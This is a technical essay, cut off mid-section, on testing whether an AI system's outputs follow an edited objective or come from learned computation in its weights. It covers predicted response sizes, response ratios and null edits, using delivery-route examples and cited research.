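# Changing an AI system's stated objective at test time to see whether its outputs follow

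## What is the difference between an explicit optimization loop and a trained network that has learned the answer?

An AI system can arrive at an answer in two ways. Each time it runs, an explicit optimization loop searches for an answer that does well on a score someone has written down. A trained network produces an answer directly, because training on many similar problems has set its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) to values that give good answers. Many systems combine the two, and then it is often unclear which part decides the output. One way to find out is to change the written score, keep the weights fixed, and see whether the outputs follow the new score.

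A delivery planner is routing a van from a depot to a customer across a river. The shortest route, 6 km, goes over a bridge, and the next shortest, 9 km, goes through a tunnel. The operator changes the planner's objective from "shortest" to "avoid the bridge". What would make the route change?

To follow a new cost, a planner has to read it and compare routes by it, as ordinary routing software does. GraphHopper's *New and Customizable Routing Profiles* describes a routing engine that accepts a small cost model with each request, so the cost can change without any retraining. For a cargo bike, one rule multiplies the priority of any stretch with steps by zero, and the returned route detours around them.

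A planner can also be a network that has learned from examples of shortest routes. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built something close to this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, on 2.9 million shortest paths through Manhattan. Given an origin and a destination, it wrote turn-by-turn directions, and for pairs that were not in its training data, 97% of its routes were the true shortest path. No step of that procedure adds up distances, which were used only to create the training examples. Editing a table of street lengths would therefore not change the trained network's directions.

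### The vocabulary

The operator edited the planner's *stated objective*, the score written into the system and read while it runs. An *explicit loop* is a programmed procedure that uses that score to search for, refine or select outputs. *Learned computation* is whatever the network does with its fixed weights.

A stated objective is often an *energy*, a number assigned to each candidate output, with lower numbers for better candidates. If the energy of a route is its length in kilometers, the bridge route scores 6 and the tunnel route 9. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) compares a system that follows its energy to a ball rolling downhill until it settles in a valley. A *cost* is an energy for plans that adds up quantities such as distance traveled or fuel used. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed. A *constraint* is a condition that an acceptable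 output must meet. In the textbook delivery problem, as *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the cost is the total travel cost of all the legs the vehicles drive, and the constraints include visiting each customer exactly once and keeping each vehicle's load within its capacity.

Programmers can turn a constraint into energy by adding a large penalty to every candidate that breaks it. For example, adding 1,000 to each route over the bridge raises the bridge's energy from 6 to 1,006, so the tunnel, at 9, has the lower energy and is chosen. In *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, Dai and Du (2026) treat this additivity as a major advantage of energies, because a new requirement can be added as another term in the sum without retraining.

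Image generators have a similar setting, called the *guidance weight*. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. At each step, an extra term can pull the image toward a caption, and the guidance weight multiplies that term. In a common variant, for an image $x$, a caption $y$ and a weight $w$, the generator is meant to produce images with probability proportional to $p(x \mid y)^{1+w} / p(x)^{w}$. If the caption is "red van", $w = 0$ gives ordinary pictures that match it, while a higher weight favors pictures that the caption makes much more likely than they would be without it.

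A loop can use an energy to improve one answer or to draw many. Gradient descent usually adjusts a network's weights during training. *Gradient descent on an output* leaves the weights alone and adjusts the answer instead:

$$y^{(t+1)} = y^{(t)} - \eta \, \nabla_y E(x, y^{(t)})$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y^{(t)}$ the candidate answer after $t$ steps, $E$ the energy and $\eta$ the step size. For the van, each step moves the path's waypoints slightly in the direction that lowers the cost. *Sampling from an energy* draws each candidate with probability proportional to $\exp(-E)$ instead of looking for the single best answer. If the energy counts kilometers, a route that is 1 km longer than another is drawn about 37% as often. Dai and Du describe several procedures for this. Langevin dynamics adds random noise to each gradient step. Metropolis–Hastings sampling draws a random candidate and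 accepts or rejects it with a probability that depends on how its energy compares with the current candidate's.

A *proposal* is a candidate or starting guess that a trained network gives to the loop. For example, the network might propose ten plausible routes, and the loop would keep the one that scores best on the objective. *Amortized inference* means training a network to output in one pass, or a few, what an optimizer or sampler would otherwise compute from scratch for each problem. It is called "amortized" because the computation is spread over many problems. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) reports that a trained network takes 0.4 milliseconds to solve a batch of 1,024 problems from a model of handwritten digits, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

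A network that has learned the answer is less flexible, and other software that computes results in advance can have the same limitation. GraphHopper also offers a "speed mode", which computes shortcuts in advance for one chosen way of scoring routes. This mode returns long routes much faster, but in version 1.0 of the engine, users could no longer adjust the scoring from one request to the next.

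### Three arrangements

An optimization loop with a neutral start reads the stated objective and begins from random noise, an empty plan, or anything else that carries no hint of this problem's answer. Many robot planners do this with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which draws many random action sequences, scores them, keeps the best few, draws new sequences near those, and repeats. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) lists CEM among the hand-designed rules that most planners of this family use.

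An explicit optimization loop may still get its score from a trained network. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) introduces Energy-Based Transformers, which start each prediction at random and refine it by gradient descent on an energy that a trained network computes. Because most of the objective is learned, an experimenter can edit little by hand beyond the terms added to the energy and the multipliers on them.

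An optimization loop can still use the objective while a trained network supplies the starting guess, the candidates or the search direction. Amos calls such systems "semi-amortized". As Dai and Du point out, descent may miss the deepest valley when an energy has several, so the starting guess alone can have a large effect on where the descent ends.

The candidate plans limit what a changed objective can do. In the planner of *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025), one component proposes several plans, a world model (a network that predicts the consequences of actions) simulates each, a critic scores the results, and the system picks the plan with the best score. Designers can add penalties or guard-rails to the scoring, but these only affect the choice among the proposed plans. If every proposed route crosses the bridge, a penalty for crossing it won't keep the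 van off it.

A trained network's help in an optimization loop is least visible when it supplies the search direction. In *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling*, Häusner, Rudzusika and colleagues (2026) work on problems with two linked blocks of unknowns, where the standard method holds one block fixed, optimizes the other, and alternates. They replace each of these inner optimizations with a network that takes the current guess and the objective's gradient and outputs the next guess. On low-dose CT reconstruction and on recovering missing entries in a matrix, this matched the accuracy of a conventional scheme 5 to 13 times faster. The networks get information about the objective at every step, but they learned their steps on a particular distribution of problems, and the paper's probabilistic guarantee covers only that distribution. If an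 edit to the objective produces a different kind of problem, a network could therefore take a bad step even when its gradient is correct.

**A network alone** uses the objective only in training, not at test time. Amos calls such a model "fully amortized" and states in the definition that it does not access the objective. The Manhattan transformer is one example. The Dreamer agents are another. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* notes that they use a world model to train a policy (a network that maps a situation straight to an action) and do not plan with the world model afterwards. Many of the routing networks that Ba and colleagues survey also fit this description. They learn from a reward equal to the negative tour length, or by imitating an expert solver, and then build a route stop by stop with learned rules. When Ba and colleagues tested how well representative solvers generalized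 without further training, many did worse than simple methods such as driving to the nearest unvisited customer.

A trained network may itself be optimizing something, even without an external optimization loop. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for options that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. This definition depends on the system's internal structure, not its input-output behavior. A trained network could meet it with an objective that emerged from training and that nobody wrote.

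The survey *World Models* (2026) makes much the same distinction, between methods that amortize planning into a policy and methods that optimize at decision time. But the distinction applies to whole systems rather than individual networks. LeCun (2022) described a scheme in which a planner finds good actions by minimizing a cost, and a policy network then trains on those actions. The trained policy can act by itself or give the planner its first guess. The same weights work in either role, so inspecting the network would not reveal which one it has.

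### The test

The experimenter runs the system, records its outputs, and then makes an *edit*, which changes the stated objective but keeps everything else the same, including the weights and any random seeds. They run the system again and compare the change in its outputs with the change expected from an optimizer (or sampler) of the edited objective. Outputs that follow the edit are evidence of an explicit optimization loop, while outputs that barely change are evidence of learned computation.

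Both readings have exceptions. A network can change its outputs without running a loop if its inputs include a description of the new problem. Ba and colleagues list a solver called URS, a single model that handles more than 100 variants of the routing problem. A working loop can also return the old answer, either because that answer is still the best one or because the search stalls near its starting guess.

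Someone with access to the code could mostly predict the test's result for an optimization loop that starts from a neutral point, or for a trained network with no loop. The test is more informative for a loop that relies partly on learned components, because the code shows that the loop uses the objective but not how much the objective affects the output.

*LePlanner* (2026) compares a trained, amortized planner with CEM, an explicit optimization loop, and acknowledges that success rates alone do not distinguish the two kinds. On PushT, a simulated pushing task, CEM's success rate rose from 34% to 90% as it executed more actions before replanning, while the trained planner's fell from 94% to 88%. The paper instead distinguishes them by how much computation each decision takes. This measures the amount of searching, but a loop can search for a long time and still return its starting guess.

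Animal psychology has used a test with the same logic since the 1980s. In outcome devaluation, as *Place vs. Response Learning* recounts, experimenters train a rat to work for food and then make the food less appealing, most often by pairing it with an injection that causes illness. If the rat then stops working, it was acting for the food rather than out of habit. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* used a gentler version. Mice drank freely for 45 minutes, either the flavor they had earned in training or another one, and the experimenters then counted lever presses that earned nothing. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the earned flavor. Because the presses went unrewarded, the mice had little chance to learn a new response to the devalued drink during the test. Freezing a network's weights serves roughly the same purpose. The parallel is imperfect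 because devaluation changes what the animal wants, whereas editing a written objective may change something the network never had access to.

Where the optimization happens matters because people can inspect and change a written objective. A network's learned objective, if it has one, is spread through the weights, and nobody can read it from them directly. This is why the question of whether a network has learned an objective also arises for designs such as Scientist AI, an inference network meant to have no goals.

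Later tests of the Manhattan transformers show how indirect the evidence about what a network has learned can be. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the turns with random legal ones, which disturbed the output without changing any cost. With a 10% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99% to 8%. They also reconstructed the street map implied by the routes of a second model, trained on random walks, and found streets with physically impossible orientations. They concluded that the transformers were very far from recovering the real map.

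Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then looked inside that sister model and found a faithful map after all. They could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy from the activity at one layer. They also found a "goal compass" that encodes the direction of the destination, and when they clamped it to north, the taxi headed north. Another single direction in the model's activity shifts its routes between random wandering and the shortest path. This direction is about as close as the network comes to an editable cost function, and finding it took probes and interventions on the internal activity of a model that covers only one city and eight possible moves.

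## How far should the output move if the loop is steering?

Before running the test, the experimenter has to work out how far optimizing the edited objective would move the output. The same edit can move it by very different amounts depending on whether the loop finds the single best output, samples from an energy function, or picks from a network's proposals.

In all the cases below, the edit adds one term to the energy, so that $E_0(y)$ becomes $E_0(y) + \lambda f(y)$. The function $f$ measures some feature of the output, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much that feature counts. For the delivery van, $f$ might be the number of kilometers driven on busy roads, which a positive $\lambda$ penalizes and a negative $\lambda$ rewards.

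### Finding the best output

Suppose the loop always returns the candidate with the lowest energy. Then as $\lambda$ rises, the value of $f$ at the output can fall or stay where it is, but it cannot rise. To prove this, take two weights $\lambda_1 < \lambda_2$ and call the best outputs at those weights $y_1$ and $y_2$. Nothing beats $y_1$ at the lower weight, and nothing beats $y_2$ at the higher one:

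$$E_0(y_1) + \lambda_1 f(y_1) \le E_0(y_2) + \lambda_1 f(y_2)$$

$$E_0(y_2) + \lambda_2 f(y_2) \le E_0(y_1) + \lambda_2 f(y_1)$$

Adding the two lines cancels every $E_0$ and leaves

$$(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)\,\bigl(f(y_2) - f(y_1)\bigr) \le 0.$$

The first factor is positive, so $f(y_2) \le f(y_1)$. Venkatraman and Lakshmanan (2013), in *Penalty Methods*, give this proof for penalty terms and also prove that $E_0$ at the output cannot fall as a positive $\lambda$ rises.

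The proof uses no derivatives, so it works for a list of routes as well as for a smooth energy. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* makes the same point about weighted objectives in general, which can involve any real-valued functions over any set. It also warns that weighting does not find a solution to every problem. Suppose the van has three routes:

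| Route | Length (km) | Busy roads (km) | Edited energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 6 | 4 | $6 + 4\lambda$ |
| Tunnel | 9 | 3 | $9 + 3\lambda$ |
| Country road | 10 | 0 | $10$ |

The bridge has the lowest energy for any $\lambda$ below 1, and the country road has the lowest energy above it. An exact optimizer would therefore still choose the bridge after an edit to $\lambda = 0.9$ but switch to the country road at 1.1. The tunnel is not the best choice at any weight, so a planner that chose it would not be minimizing this energy.

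The rule is easy to satisfy, though. A network that ignores $\lambda$ returns the same $f$ every time and never breaks it. A stricter check comes from rearranging the second inequality, with the unedited objective ($\lambda_1 = 0$) as the starting point:

$$0 \le E_0(y_2) - E_0(y_1) \le \lambda_2\,\bigl(f(y_1) - f(y_2)\bigr)$$

An exact optimizer never raises the original energy $E_0$ by more than it lowers the added term. If $E_0$ falls after the edit, the loop had not found the best output beforehand. The experimenter can check both conditions without knowing the true optimum.

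For a smooth energy, calculus also gives the size of the response. The slope is zero at the optimum $y^*$, so $\nabla E_0(y^*) + \lambda \nabla f(y^*) = 0$. If $\lambda$ increases slightly, $y^*$ has to move so that the slope stays zero. Differentiating with respect to $\lambda$ gives $H\,\frac{dy^*}{d\lambda} + \nabla f(y^*) = 0$, and therefore

$$\frac{dy^*}{d\lambda} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla f(y^*).$$

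$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the edited energy, which describes how sharply that energy curves in each direction. The formula is a case of the implicit function theorem. *Influence functions and regularity tangents for efficient active learning* (2024) suggests "extremum sensitivity formula" as a better name and notes that it resembles a step of Newton's method, which also multiplies a gradient by the inverse of $H$.

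The output should move furthest in the directions where the original objective $E_0$ curves least. For example, if $E_0 = \tfrac{1}{2}(10a^2 + b^2)$ and we add $\lambda f$ with $f = a + b$, which pushes equally on $a$ and $b$, the optimum moves by $-0.1\lambda$ in $a$ and by $-\lambda$ in $b$. A system that only nudged its output against the gradient of $f$ would move both by the same amount. The direction of a response can therefore be as informative as its size.

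Inverting $H$ takes most of the computation, but *On Differentiating Parameterized Argmin and Argmax Problems with Application to Bi-level Optimization* (2016) points out that the same inverse works for every parameter at a given optimum. An experimenter can therefore predict the responses to many small edits with little extra computation. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) uses the formula to explain a change that has already happened. When an optimizer recommends new settings for an industrial process, the method divides the change in settings among the inputs and production targets that caused it.

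### Sampling from an energy

A sampler gives different outputs from run to run, so the prediction is about averages. After the edit, it draws each output with probability

$$p_\lambda(y) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{E_0(y) + \lambda f(y)}{T}\right).$$

The temperature $T$ sets how strictly the sampler favors low energies. If $\lambda$ increases slightly, the logarithm of each output's probability changes at the rate $-(f(y) - \bar f)/T$, where $\bar f$ is the current average of $f$. The $\bar f$ appears because the probabilities must still add up to 1. Outputs with more $f$ than average become rarer, and outputs with less become more common. Multiplying each change by $f(y)$ and averaging over the samples gives

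$$\frac{d\bar f}{d\lambda} = -\frac{\overline{f^2} - \bar f^{\,2}}{T} = -\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{T}.$$

A variance is never negative, so the average of $f$ cannot rise with $\lambda$. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with an argument similar to the proof for the exact minimizer. It starts from the fact that the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is never negative. For any two weights, this gives one inequality in each direction, and adding the two shows that the average can only move one way.

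The two kinds of loop also respond by about the same amount when the temperature is low. Near a smooth minimum, the variance of $f$ is about $T\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla f$. Dividing by $T$ gives the rate at which $f$ falls for an exact minimizer.

Suppose 20% of a generator's samples have some property and the edit rewards it with weight $w$ at $T = 1$. (In the notation above, $f$ is $-1$ for samples with the property and 0 for the rest, and $\lambda = w$.) The reward multiplies the odds of the property by $e^w$, so they rise from 0.25 to 0.68 at $w = 1$ (a share of about 40%) and to 1.85 at $w = 2$ (about 65%). The variance formula gives the initial slope of the share, $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ per unit of $w$. A straight line with that slope predicts 52% at $w = 2$, which is too low because the variance grows as the share approaches one half.

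The same reward has much less effect on a rare property. If only 0.1% of samples have it, a weight of 2 raises the share to 0.7%, even with a perfect sampler. If the original generator never produces it, no weight will make it appear. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that, for language models, an infinite weight maximizes the reward only among outputs to which the original model gives some probability.

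The experimenter can often predict the response from the unedited samples alone, by weighting each sample by $\exp(-\lambda f/T)$ and recomputing the averages. This requires enough samples of the kind the edit favors. It also assumes the system draws exactly from the edited distribution, which isn't true of guided diffusion models.

The prediction has to use $f$ as written, which may differ from the property its designers had in mind. Often $f$ is itself a trained network, and its errors matter more as its weight grows. Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, study robot policies steered in this way by a learned score. If the score is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ and has weight $\beta$, the probability of any event differs from its intended value by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}(e^{2\beta\varepsilon} - 1)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that limit is 0.11 at a weight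 of 1 but 0.86 at a weight of 5. A system could therefore respond fully to a heavily weighted classifier and still show little of the property the classifier is meant to measure.

### Picking the best of N proposals

If a loop only chooses among $N$ candidates from a network, its response can go no further than the best candidate, and we can calculate that limit with basic statistics.

Suppose the network's candidates are independent and their values on the new score follow a normal distribution. The probability that all $N$ of them fall below $x$ is $\Phi(x)^N$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability and $\phi$ its density. The expected best score, in standard deviations above the average, is therefore

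$$N \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,\phi(x)\,dx.$$

*Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the general form of this integral, which a computer can evaluate numerically. For 16 candidates, the result is about 1.77 standard deviations. It grows slowly with the number of candidates. The table in *Expected values of normal order statistics* gives 1.54 for 10 candidates, 1.87 for 20 and 2.15 for 39.

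That is the gain when the loop selects on the added term alone. The loop gains less if it also has to keep the old energy low. When $E_0$ and $\lambda f$ vary independently and by equal amounts across the candidates, the expected improvement in $f$ with 16 candidates is $1.77/\sqrt{2}$, or 1.25 standard deviations. Raising $\lambda$ brings the improvement closer to 1.77 but never past it. That limit is lower when the candidates are similar, and it halves to 0.88 if every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.75.

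If a candidate either has a property or lacks it, the share of outputs with that property is limited to the chance that at least one of the $N$ candidates has it. With 16 candidates, a property present in 20% of proposals can appear in up to 97% of outputs, but one present in 1% of proposals can appear in only 15%.

Selection also limits how far the whole distribution can move. No output can become more than $N$ times as common as it was among the proposals. Dai and Du give the maximum KL divergence as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or 1.84 for 16 proposals. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, in the limit it considers, picking the best of $N$ achieves the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence. But $N$ has to grow exponentially with the divergence, so each extra unit of divergence requires about 2.7 times as many proposals.

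Some systems pick among the candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\beta R)$ for a reward $R$. Two things then limit the response. According to *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026), the divergence is at most

$$\log \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,e^{-\beta R_{\max}}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With 16 candidates and $\beta R_{\max} = 1$, this is 0.90. Unlimited candidates would raise it only to 1, while an unlimited weight would raise it to $\log 16$, or 2.77. An experimenter who sees a weak response to a light weight should therefore try a heavier weight before generating more candidates.

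Saving all the network's proposals lets the experimenter separate the loop's effect on the result from the network's. The experimenter can rescore the proposals with the edited objective and check whether the loop returned the best one. If it did, the loop followed the edit as far as the network's proposals allowed.

### The response ratio

These predictions make it possible to put different systems on one scale. The *response ratio* is

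$$R = \frac{\text{observed change in the output}}{\text{change that an exact optimizer or sampler of the edited objective would make}}.$$

A ratio of 0% means the output did not respond, and 100% means it moved as far as it should have. A negative ratio means it moved the wrong way, and a ratio above 100% means it overshot. The observed change is measured from the system's own output under the original objective, which may not have been at the old optimum. If the output has several dimensions, the experimenter can count only movement in the predicted direction. For a sampler, the ratio uses averages instead of single outputs. For example, if the share of outputs with some property rises from 20% to 30% when it should have reached 40%, the ratio is 50%.

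A case with a single number as its output can be worked out in full. Let $E_0 = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-2)^2$, so that the best output is 2. The network has learned this and supplies 2 as its starting guess. The experimenter then adds $\tfrac{1}{2}(y+1)^2$, which on its own would favor $-1$. The slope of the edited energy is

$$(y - 2) + (y + 1) = 2y - 1,$$

which is zero at $y = 0.5$. An exact optimizer would therefore move the output by $-1.5$.

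The loop takes gradient steps of size 0.1, so each step replaces $y$ with $y - 0.1(2y - 1) = 0.8y + 0.1$. This removes 20% of the remaining distance to the new optimum. After $k$ steps the output is

$$y_k = 0.8^k \cdot 2 + (1 - 0.8^k)\cdot 0.5.$$

| Steps | Output | Response ratio | Share of excess energy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.70 | 20% | 36% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 49% | 74% |
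| 10 | 0.66 | 89% | 99% |

The same network, loop and edit give a response ratio of 20% or 89%, depending only on the number of steps. After one step, the output is a weighted average of 80% starting guess and 20% new optimum, so in a sense the network determines the answer. But the 20% alone doesn't show that the loop is faulty, because with more steps the loop would determine most of the output.

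The experimenter should therefore run both the old objective and the edited one at several step counts. If the loop is steering, the unedited output stays at 2 at every count, while the edited output approaches 0.5 along the curve above. At zero steps the loop has not acted, so any response there comes from the network, perhaps because its inputs describe the edit. If the ratio stays the same at every step count, the loop is adding nothing. If it rises and levels off well below 100%, something is holding the output back, such as a second valley or a rule that keeps the output close to the proposal.

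Changing the starting guess is another check. In this example, moving the guess by 1 moves the output by 0.8 after one step, 0.51 after three and 0.11 after ten. Each of these numbers and the response ratio for the same number of steps add up to 1. If a real system's output followed neither the edit nor the starting guess, some other part of the system would have to determine it.

*Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2019) proves a more general version of the step-count result. The response after a limited number of gradient steps is a partial sum, which approaches $-H^{-1}\nabla f$ if each step shrinks the error. In a direction where the edited energy has curvature $h$, steps of size $\eta$ give a response ratio of $1 - (1 - \eta h)^k$ after $k$ steps. With $\eta = 0.1$, a direction with curvature 10 responds fully in one step, while a direction with curvature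 0.1 covers about 10% of the distance in ten. A single ratio for a large output, such as an image, can hide this difference.

Step size can also produce misleading ratios. In the worked example, a first step of size 0.9 would overshoot the optimum and give a ratio of 180%. The added term also increases the curvature. With $\lambda = 30$ the curvature is 31, and even a step of size 0.1 more than doubles the distance from the optimum each time. Raising the weight to get a clearer response may therefore make the loop diverge.

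For large edits, the denominator of the response ratio also needs an exact solution. In this example, the local formula at $\lambda = 0$ gives a movement of $-3$ per unit of $\lambda$. For $\lambda = 0.1$ it predicts $-0.3$, which is close to the optimum's true movement of $-0.27$. But for $\lambda = 1$ it predicts $-3$, twice the true movement, so a perfect optimizer would appear to have a response ratio of 50%.

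### Where these predictions break down

When an energy has several valleys, a loop that only moves downhill may barely respond to an edit. Take $E_0 = (y^2 - 1)^2 - 0.05y$, which has a valley near $1$ and a slightly shallower one near $-1$. Adding $0.1y$ makes the valley near $-1$ deeper, so an exact optimizer jumps from about $1$ to about $-1$. Gradient descent from the old optimum moves by only about $-0.0125$, a response ratio of 0.6%, even though it follows the edited gradient at every step. It would stay in the right-hand valley until the coefficient of the added term reached about 1.6, where that valley disappears.

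More starting points would help here, but more steps would not. Dai and Du treat these as separate uses of computation, with extra steps refining a candidate and restarts supplying more candidates to compare by energy. Varying the number of random starts can therefore reveal a response that extra steps cannot. The local formula does not protect against this problem, because it follows only one solution of the zero-slope equation. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) cautions that this solution may not even be a minimum.

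The formula also requires an invertible $H$, which rules out energies that are flat in some direction. If $E_0 = \tfrac{1}{2}(a + b - 2)^2$, every pair of numbers that adds up to 2 is equally good. Adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(a - b)^2$ makes $(1, 1)$ the only optimum for any $\lambda > 0$. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and steps of size 0.1, a loop that starts from $(2, 0)$ covers 2% of the distance to $(1, 1)$ in ten steps, and its energy is then about 0.02 above the minimum. For flat energies, the experimenter should report both distance and energy, because a loop that has hardly moved can still have an almost optimal output.

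Hard constraints can keep an output from reaching the optimum that the formula predicts. If the worked example also required $y \ge 1.5$, the best allowed output after the edit would be 1.5. An experimenter who compared it with the predicted 0.5 would calculate a response ratio of 33% for a perfect optimizer. The monotonicity proof still holds, because it compares only allowed candidates.

When a penalty stands in for a constraint, a small leftover violation is not evidence that the loop failed to respond to the penalty. Venkatraman and Lakshmanan prove that the penalized solution approaches the constrained one as the weight goes to infinity, so some violation can remain at a finite weight. In the worked example, the added term pulls $y$ toward $-1$, but even with $\lambda = 10$ the exact optimum is $-0.73$.

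For samplers, the variance formula assumes that the run is long enough for the starting point not to matter. In *Markovian perturbation, response and fluctuation dissipation theorem*, Dembo and Deuschel (2007) study the physicists' version of the formula, which links a system's response to its ordinary fluctuations. At equilibrium, the link holds for every small perturbation they consider. Away from equilibrium, the response also depends on the process and on how the perturbation enters it, so the variance of a short run's samples is not enough to predict the response.

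Even a long run of Langevin dynamics can be slightly off, because it samples exactly only as its step size goes to zero. For the energy $y^2$ and steps of size 0.1, its samples have a variance of 0.56 instead of 0.50. An experimenter who used that variance to predict the effect of an added term $\lambda y$ would overestimate the response by 11%.

Linear predictions also fail where a small change in the energy has a large effect, which is why *Structures of nonequilibrium fluctuations*, a 2010 work on the physics of such responses, excludes phase transitions. A similar problem arises when a sampler's energy has two deep, well-separated valleys. A modest weight should move most of the samples from one valley to the other, but a run that never crosses between them will show only the small shift within its own valley.

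## Which edits tell the two explanations apart?

An edit to the stated objective is informative only if the two explanations predict different outputs for it. If the explicit loop determines the output, the output should move to the best answer under the edited objective. If the network determines it, the output should remain what the network's training and inputs produce. Suppose that after an edit, the delivery van's planner would take a detour 95% of the time if the loop determines its route and 5% of the time if the network does. Seeing the detour multiplies the odds in favor of the loop by 19. If both explanations predict the bridge with equal probability, the factor is 1, however many times the test is repeated.

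### Moving the optimum

A large change in the objective's numbers can leave the best answer unchanged. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid world, where an agent earned 1 for reaching and covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. The network instead learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 if none was. In a grid with two goal blocks, one always stays visible, so the network's output for reaching a goal dropped to about 0, while other moves scored slightly below 0. Agents trained on this reward still did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the correct one, because reaching a goal still scored highest. An experimenter who mistook this change for a strong edit would have expected a large response and wrongly blamed the network when none came.

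The experimenter therefore has to solve the edited problem independently. Brute force is enough for small cases. A van with 10 stops can visit them in 3,628,800 orders, which a computer can check one by one. With 15 stops there are 1.3 trillion orders, so the experimenter needs an exact solver.

In *EnerGNN*, Triantafyllou and Papathanasiou (2026) describe a system that learns an energy for a set of yes-or-no decisions and passes it to an exact solver together with written constraints. Their edits left the learned energy unchanged and banned part of the original best answer, a method others could copy. For example, when they closed one of the factories used in the best plan for a cell therapy supply chain, an average of 3.84 of the plan's 16 decisions about which factories to open changed. Merely removing the closed factory would have changed one. The other changes suggest optimization because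 they come from reorganizing the plan around the closure.

Counting changed decisions can overstate the response when many answers are nearly tied, since a tiny edit may then replace one good answer with a very different one. Triantafyllou and Papathanasiou also measured how far each output fell short of the best value for the modified problem, which requires an exact solution. A standard solver took about an hour on average to solve the unedited factory problem but 0.14 seconds to solve an auction problem with 175 possible bids, so the auction is the better choice for a test that needs hundreds of exact solutions.

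### Edits that should change nothing

A null edit changes the written objective but leaves the correct output unchanged. It measures how much the output moves for irrelevant reasons, such as a network's sensitivity to unfamiliar numbers. A real edit has to move the output by more than that to count as evidence. Null edits can't show that a loop steers, because a network that ignores the objective would also keep its output the same.

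Adding a constant to the total energy is the simplest null edit. Every candidate's energy changes by the same amount, so the ranking and the gradients stay the same. A sampler's probabilities don't change either, because the constant cancels when they are normalized to add up to 1. However, the edit can affect a loop that stops once the energy falls below a fixed threshold.

Adding a constant to every *step* can change which route is shorter. If the 6 km bridge route has 12 road segments and the 9 km tunnel route has 4, an extra kilometer per segment makes the bridge route 18 km and the tunnel route 13 km.

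Multiplying the whole energy by a positive number does not move its lowest point, so it is a null edit for an exact minimizer. For a sampler, it is equivalent to changing the temperature. If energy is measured in kilometers, doubling it means that a route 1 km longer than another is sampled 14% as often instead of 37% as often. Doubling also affects a minimizer that has not finished. The three-step gradient loop in the earlier worked example stopped at 1.27 on its way from 2 to 0.5. With the energy doubled and the step size unchanged, it would reach 0.82. If the output moves after rescaling, an experimenter should try more steps before suspecting the network.

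*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which changes to a reward leave a planner's behavior unchanged, for problems with finitely many states and no time limit. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant preserves the set of optimal policies but not "Boltzmann-rational" policies, which choose each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its advantage over the alternatives. Both kinds of policy stay the same if the experimenter moves reward between the possible results of an action, provided the action's expected reward doesn't change. For instance, if a drawbridge is equally likely to be up or down, the experimenter can add 1 to the reward for finding it down and subtract 1 from the reward for finding it up.

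That transfer is null only if the planner uses the same probabilities. If the chance of an open drawbridge is 80% in its world model, the same edit makes the bridge look better or worse to the planner. Skalse and colleagues prove that when two environments have different transition probabilities, a transfer that is null in one can set the expected rewards in the other to any values. The experimenter should therefore calculate this kind of null edit from the planner's own model.

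For planners, the most useful null edit is *potential-based reward shaping*. The experimenter assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state $s$. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the edit adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward, where the discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this leaves optimal policies unchanged for any choice of potential. They also proved that any other added reward can change the optimal policy unless the experimenter knows more about the task.

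The van example shows why this works. Suppose the bridge route has legs of 2 and 4 km, the tunnel route has legs of 3 and 6 km, and each leg's penalty is its length. The edit gives each place a height, then adds the height a leg gains to its penalty or subtracts the height it loses. If the junction before the bridge has height 3 and every other place has height 0, the bridge penalties become 5 and 1, and the tunnel penalties stay at 3 and 6. The totals are still 6 and 9, so a planner that compares whole routes stays with the bridge. A planner that looks only one leg ahead switches from the bridge (2 against 3) to the tunnel (3 against 5).

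The cancellation depends on where plans end. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) gives the total reward of a plan of $H$ steps after shaping as

$$R' = R + \gamma^H \Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0).$$

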